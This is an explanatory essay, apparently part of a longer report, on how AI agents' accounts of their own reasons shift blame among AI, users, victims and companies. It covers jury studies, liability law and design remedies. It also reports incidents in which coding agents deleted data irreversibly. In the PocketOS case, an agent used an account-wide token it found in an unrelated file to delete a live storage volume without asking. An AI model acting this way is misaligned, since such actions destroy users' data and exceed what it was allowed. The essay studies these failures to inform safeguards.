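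Proportional leakage counts only the increase beyond what rescaling would produce. Removing the AI leaves 85 points, so dividing each remaining share by 0.85 brings the total back to 100. The author finished 13.2 points above his rescaled share and the friend 3.8 above his, for a proportional leakage of about 17 points. Another juror started from the same first verdict and finished with 12, 47 and 41, which is 8 points of absolute leakage but no proportional leakage.

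Of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The leakage went to the user alone in 31 verdicts, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage appeared in 26 (27%) of the 95 verdicts where the researchers could calculate it.

The higher figure measures misplaced blame only if the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as some jurors thought. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." If the remaining parties should instead split the AI's share according to their own fault, the lower figure is the relevant one. Neither figure shows that blaming the AI made the final verdicts worse for victims. Every juror had the chance to blame the AI at first, so there was no comparison group that had never considered it.

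Leakage can reduce the amount a victim collects. Suppose the friend has no money and each defendant owes only its own share. Under the juror's second verdict, the author would collect $30,000 from the company, instead of the $55,000 he would have collected if the company had taken on the AI's share. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. The author could then collect $75,000, which is everything except his own share, from the company alone. This would not help victims who had received the AI's blame themselves.

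In the last stage, the researchers explained how fault would translate into money, including thresholds at which a victim would lose everything or a company would owe the full amount. Of 258 verdicts by jurors who had learned of such a threshold, only 10 crossed it. When jurors explained these changes, they didn't mention the money, so people's stated reasons, like those of AI agents, can evidently leave out a likely cause. One juror raised a company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would owe the full amount, and justified this by supposing that the company had led the user to believe the data was safe, though nothing in the story suggested it had.

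### Does the agent's own account shift the blame?

The AI systems in the stories used by Carro and Lagnado and by Nguyen and colleagues never explained themselves, so neither study varied what an agent said about its reasons. Instead, the narrator described the AI's reasoning, writing that it "analyzed various options" before hacking the bank, or that GenAIZ "assumed" the old orders were irrelevant. In the bank stories, this wording changed along with the facts about who had chosen the crime, so the effects of the wording can't be separated from those of the facts.

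Nguyen describes GenAIZ as having a belief in the accident with the lost orders, but only as having "memorized and regurgitated" the text in the one with the novel. Jurors assigned the AI some fault about equally often, in 37% of verdicts on the lost orders and 40% on the novel. The comparison is only suggestive because the accidents differ in many other ways, but mental language was clearly not necessary for people to blame the machine.

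The same study provides some evidence that seeing a mind in machines matters little to how much people blame them. At the end, jurors rated how well the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves. Those who gave higher ratings had assigned GenAIZ hardly any more fault. The correlation was 0.12 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.25. But the jurors were not rating GenAIZ itself, and their general opinion of chatbots may not predict well how they react to a particular agent that says it was careless.

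However, according to Carro and Lagnado, Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) found that perceiving a mind in an AI made people blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

How much blame could shift from developers to an AI agent depends partly on how responsible people think machines can be. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 26 entities, including 14 AI systems, on their capacity to do right or wrong. The highest-rated AI was a self-driving Tesla, about level with a chimpanzee and below a corporation. Ladak and colleagues suggest that responsibility might be deflected from developers if people rated an AI as highly as a corporation, but none of these systems was rated that highly.

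Lima and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of an agent's stated reason. They told 209 people about a company whose AI had rejected a job applicant named Taylor. In different versions of the story, the AI gave no explanation, said that Taylor lacked experience, or said that it had rejected Taylor because she was a woman. The acceptable reason, lack of experience, had no detectable effect on how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the company using it. The sexist reason increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI.

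A bad reason led people to ask who had built or chosen such a system, which is nearly the reverse of what critics fear. In a second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital AI that had failed to treat a woman's heart attack symptoms as urgent. The sexist reason again increased blame for the developer most, but it also made people blame the AI slightly more than an acceptable reason did.

These experiments are a limited test of the critics' argument. Lima and colleagues designed the first one to detect medium-sized effects, so a small shift in blame could have gone unnoticed. Their AI gave a reason for its decision, but it didn't say it had been careless or should have known better. They also cite an early study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistakes.

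None of this work tests whether an agent's words make people see it as the author of what happened. To test this, researchers could describe the same deletion to everyone and vary only the explanation. Some people would read "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", and others would read that the software had followed a link to the wrong folder and had permission to delete what it found there. If critics are right, the first group should blame the agent more and the company less than the second group does. Participants should rate each party separately, because if the ratings had to total 100%, raising one party's blame would force another's down.

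### The person nearest the machine

Crane, the PocketOS founder, published his agent's confession in full but blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", Cursor and Railway. "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API," he wrote, in a passage that Live Science quotes, and he said he had contacted lawyers. The confession helped his case, because it listed safety rules that the product had failed to follow. As with the sexist hiring AI, an incriminating account seems to have directed attention toward the companies. Crane is only one person, though, and he had his own reasons to blame others, since the token the agent used was his company's.

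In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files after he had told it to change only a copy. The copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals, and the agent followed them. Although the agent admitted fault, telling him "I broke something," he was reportedly criticized when he posted the story on Reddit. According to InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026), a bot that summarized the replies said commenters had roasted him for neglecting basic development practices.

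In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it by shifting blame to the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened.

If an agent's reasons make it look like the author of an act, its user should get less blame, as Brown did when his AI came up with the crime. Elish's idea instead predicts that the user, as a crumple zone, will get more blame than he deserves. Both can happen in turn. People may blame the agent while that is an option, then blame whoever was closest to it when they need someone who can pay. The absolute measure in Nguyen's study fits this, since the AI's blame went to the user more often than to the victim. In both cases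 the company could escape some of the blame, so an explanation that makes the user look less guilty doesn't necessarily bring people closer to holding the company responsible.

### What the law does with the agent's share

Treating an agent as an author need not excuse the company behind it. When an employee carelessly injures someone at work, American law generally adds the employee's share of the fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If courts treated agents like employees, an agent's admission that it was careless would increase what the company owed.

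The European Union instead treats software as a product. Its new Product Liability Directive covers AI systems and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. It therefore matters much less whether the agent was careless, or whether it decided or malfunctioned, than whether it was as safe as people are entitled to expect. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

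The directive would not have helped in the cases described here, even if they had happened in Europe. Only natural persons can claim under it, which rules out a company like PocketOS. It covers the destruction of data unless the data is used for professional purposes, so it would probably exclude Baude's lecture notes.

Some European victims could still lose compensation when blame shifts from a company to the user of its agent. Courts can reduce an award if the injured person was also at fault, and someone whose agent wipes her family photographs is both its user and its victim. Any blame she gets for giving it careless instructions could therefore reduce her compensation. If the user is someone else, the shift shouldn't affect the victim's compensation, because a company cannot reduce what it owes by pointing to a third party who contributed to the damage.

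## Can design keep the benefit and prevent the wrong conclusions?

Courts decide who pays after an agent has done damage, but designers can influence beforehand what people conclude from its account of itself. As a compromise, both sides could accept agents that still cite goals and beliefs, as long as the design keeps users from concluding more than the account supports. The design might include a notice that the agent is a machine, more careful wording, evidence next to the account, or a statement of how far the account applies.

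### Telling people what they are dealing with

Telling people that the agent is a machine would meet the condition set by those who defend designing machines to seem intentional. Google's Duplex, a program that phones businesses to make appointments, says "hmm" and "uh" as a human caller might. The defenders would accept these hesitations if Duplex first introduced itself as a program.

This condition protects people only if knowing that something is a machine affects what they attribute to it. van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, describe three earlier experiments in which this knowledge made no difference to children. In one, children played with a robot, and researchers then explained its technology and let them control it, but the children still felt it was a companion. In another, children watched someone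 program a robot and still thought it had feelings and free will. In the third, introducing the robot as a machine instead of a friend did not change whether children thought it had mental abilities.

A child can know that people built a robot and control it, yet still believe that it has a mind. Van Straten and colleagues therefore told children what the robot lacked. Each of 144 Dutch children aged eight or nine spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times, telling half of the children that the robot had no human intelligence, self-awareness, emotions, identity or social understanding. After the story, for example, the experimenter explained that someone had put the story into the robot's computer beforehand. The other children heard unrelated facts, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales.

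Children who heard about the missing capacities saw the robot as less alive and less like themselves. They also trusted it less. The researchers defined trust as believing in someone's honesty and benevolence, which is close to good-faith trust. The children felt just as close to the robot, but closeness also fell in a later experiment with 276 children, where the robot itself gave this kind of information. So disclosure can work if it addresses the specific belief that needs correcting, but few products could interrupt their users with disclosures more than once a minute.

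The evidence on adults is less encouraging. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three short videos about language models, based on Dennett's three stances. One explained how the models generate text, one described the tasks they suit, and one presented them as companions with intentions. After watching one video or none, 470 American adults rated the extent to which language models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a seven-point scale.

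The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The video about mechanisms did not lower ratings below those of people who saw no video. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since they averaged 1.62 outside the companion group. Ratings of cognitive capacities such as knowing and reasoning had more room to fall, averaging 4.47, but the video about mechanisms didn't lower those either. It did make people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15, against 4.70 with no video), which may not be a desirable effect for a safety notice.

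In a second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional AI that Kim and colleagues had used. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. When Theta's explanation contradicted itself, people who had seen the video about mechanisms agreed with 57% of its answers, compared with 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues had made half of these answers correct, so rejecting them didn't necessarily make people more accurate.

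Disclosure can also do harm. Some states, including New York and California, are asking companies to remind users that chatbots are not real, according to WUWM (2026). Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders can help in some contexts but could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. This is an opinion about companion chatbots, and the risk is probably small for someone using a coding agent. But that user already knows the agent is an AI, so a reminder adds little. Crane knew he was questioning a language model and still presented its reply as testimony.

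### Changing the words

The obvious fix is to remove the words critics object to, such as "decided" and "believed". In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether such words affect trust. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants, and wrote a human-like and a technical description of each. Participants saw one product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other in technical terms. When asked which they would trust for their own use, they picked the product with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. The margin of error is about 1.4 points if we treat the choices as independent, so a large overall preference is unlikely.

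Words about knowing and thinking seemed to be an exception in the first of two surveys, where people chose products described this way 56.5% of the time, but the product seems to have mattered more than the type of wording. When Inie and colleagues used the same kind of wording for different products, the preference disappeared (49.8%). People still preferred the human-like descriptions of the recommendation systems and personal assistants from the first survey, even though these descriptions now emphasized agency instead of thought. Some participants distrusted both products and chose the one they distrusted less, so their choices don't show how much they trusted either one.

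Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or technical wording, and measured 13 opinions before and after. Three of these were how people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for a harm. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three responsibility rankings, and was inconclusive on the other.

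This is fairly good evidence against a large immediate effect on opinions about AI in general, but weaker evidence about blame. For the texts about language models alone, the results on the responsibility of the user and the AI were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also had 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks, to check that a single reading could change opinions. They became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, but ranked the responsibility of users and developers much as before. The check therefore doesn't show that the responsibility rankings would have changed if wording did matter.

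Both studies varied how people describe AI, not how an agent describes itself. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) comes closer, because it varied the chatbot's own design and how sociably the chatbot conversed. Users rated the most humanlike version as more "humanlike", but not as more intelligent, competent or conscious.

Wording may also have an effect that trust ratings don't measure. Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, had 51 people work with an industrial robot described in either human-like or technical terms. General trust did not differ, but people found the robot more transparent when it was described in human-like terms. If that holds up in larger samples, human-like wording may make people feel that they understand a machine without making them trust it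 more.

*A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, March 2026) presents a platform that could test self-description directly. A simulated wheeled robot drives around a bookshop or a small flat while a language model describes its actions in terms of beliefs and intentions, purposes, or mechanisms. On its way to the wellness books, the robot may report that it believes it knows where it is going, that the goal of its movement is to reach the shelf, or that it is sending a velocity command to its motors. Researchers can show people the same recording with each description, or with none, so that only the description varies. The paper gives sample dialogues but no results from participants.

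The samples show how hard it is to change only the wording. When a user tells the robot that it looks dirty, the robot in the version with beliefs and intentions agrees that it needs a wash, which adds a claim about its condition. The mechanistic version has a fault that few readers would notice. It gives velocities of −1.56 and −1.59, which are exactly the coordinates of the wellness shelf, so the language model has apparently reported the destination as a speed. Technical wording generated by a language model can be just as unfaithful as talk of beliefs, and Pisaneschi and colleagues would do better to take such figures straight from the robot's control software.

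Most customers wouldn't understand even correct figures. Someone in the bookshop can't work out from a velocity command where the robot is heading, but she would understand "I'm going to the cash desk" at once. The defenders' main objection to mechanistic wording is that people with no technical training may be unable to predict the agent at all without knowing its goals.

The objection is strong against motor commands but weaker against mechanistic facts in plain English. A user needs little expertise to understand "This token can delete every volume in the account" and to predict from it what an agent could do. To predict what the agent will try to do, the user also needs to know its goal. A designer who wants to help users predict an agent's behavior therefore has reason to include both the goal and the mechanistic facts.

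### Adding evidence

Designers can also leave an explanation as it is and show people what supports it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built and tested a tool that does this for answers about scientific papers. The tool splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and shows what the answer left out.

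In a test of PaperTrail, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts about Mars exploration, each about 300 words long and written by a language model. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that linked to passages in the papers. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.44).

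Lower trust did not lead people to change the drafts more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (word edits between draft and final text) / (words in the longer text)

Reliance is the share of a draft's words that an editor doesn't replace, leaving out common words such as "the". If an editor replaces 50 of a draft's 200 counted words, reliance is 1 − 50/200, or 0.75. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.31).

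A false claim left in the text misleads the next reader however skeptical the editor felt, so lowering editors' stated trust is not enough. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface distracted people from editing. They also suggest that the interface's openness may have reassured people even as it made them doubt the model, or that it may have raised trust for some and lowered it for others.

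But the study doesn't show that people left mistakes in the drafts. Someone who corrects one false number among 200 words has a reliance score of 0.995, while someone who only polishes the style may score far lower. To find out whether the warnings helped, researchers would have to count the remaining errors.

Participants also rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary interface (4.48 versus 5.05). In a separate test, its software found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked, so the absence of a warning doesn't mean that a statement is sound. Showing arguments for and against an answer is a simpler option, and it did better than showing one-sided arguments in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

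Much of the relevant evidence about an agent is in its command log. Software could link each sentence of the agent's account to the commands that support it and flag any sentence without support. It would have flagged the PocketOS agent's statement that it "decided" to act.

### Stating how far an explanation applies

An explanation could also state how it was produced, what record supports it and in which cases it should hold. The table below rewrites the PocketOS account in this form. The author, not the agent or any company, wrote this version, using only facts already given. The rewritten account would begin with a notice: "A language model generated the agent's reply after the deletion, when Crane asked for its reasons. The reply may not identify the cause."

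| Statement | What supports it | Where it should hold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch in staging. | Crane's account and the agent's reply | This task; other tasks need testing |
| It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. | Crane's account; the command log can confirm it | This deletion only |
| The token gave access to the whole account, and the old endpoint carried out delete requests immediately. | Crane's and Railway's accounts | Any program with this token, unless someone withdraws the token or changes the endpoint |
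| The agent did not check whether the volume's identifier was shared across environments. | The agent's reply; a full log can confirm it | This deletion only |
| The agent may have treated the volume as part of staging. | The agent's reply alone | Unknown; rerunning the task in a safe copy with the volume labeled as live could test it |
| The cause of the model's choice to delete instead of asking is unknown. | No published account identifies it | No basis for expecting the agent to ask next time |

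The goal is still in the first row, so a reader can still predict that the agent will keep trying to clear the error. The apology and the claim that the agent violated every principle it was given are gone. The most useful warning is now the one about the token, which applies to any program that holds it, however well that program explains its actions.

None of the experiments described here tested explanations in this form. Hong and Roth's volunteers seemed to benefit when an explanation stated a rule that the next question tested, which suggests that stating the scope could help. But people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues grew more confident as explanations got longer, without getting better at spotting errors. A table with a column of sources might raise readers' confidence in the same way. Language models can invent sources and limits as easily as motives, so software should fill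 in the record from the log, and engineers should set the limits by testing.

A good test would give one group only the agent's reason and another group the reason plus a statement of which cases it applies to, then ask both groups to predict what the agent will do in new cases. If the statement works, the second group should predict as well as the first in the cases where the reason applies and be less confident in the others. If the second group were less confident in every case, the statement would only have made people more suspicious.

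Defenders could fairly reply that nobody will read a six-row table to learn where a robot is going. A short statement of the goal is enough for routine actions that are easy to reverse. The table makes more sense after a failure, or when an agent asks for permission to do something it can't undo. In the PocketOS case the agent didn't ask, so even a perfect explanation would have come too late. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the same delay on the old endpoint would have given Crane time to stop the agent's deletion, whatever he believed about the agent.
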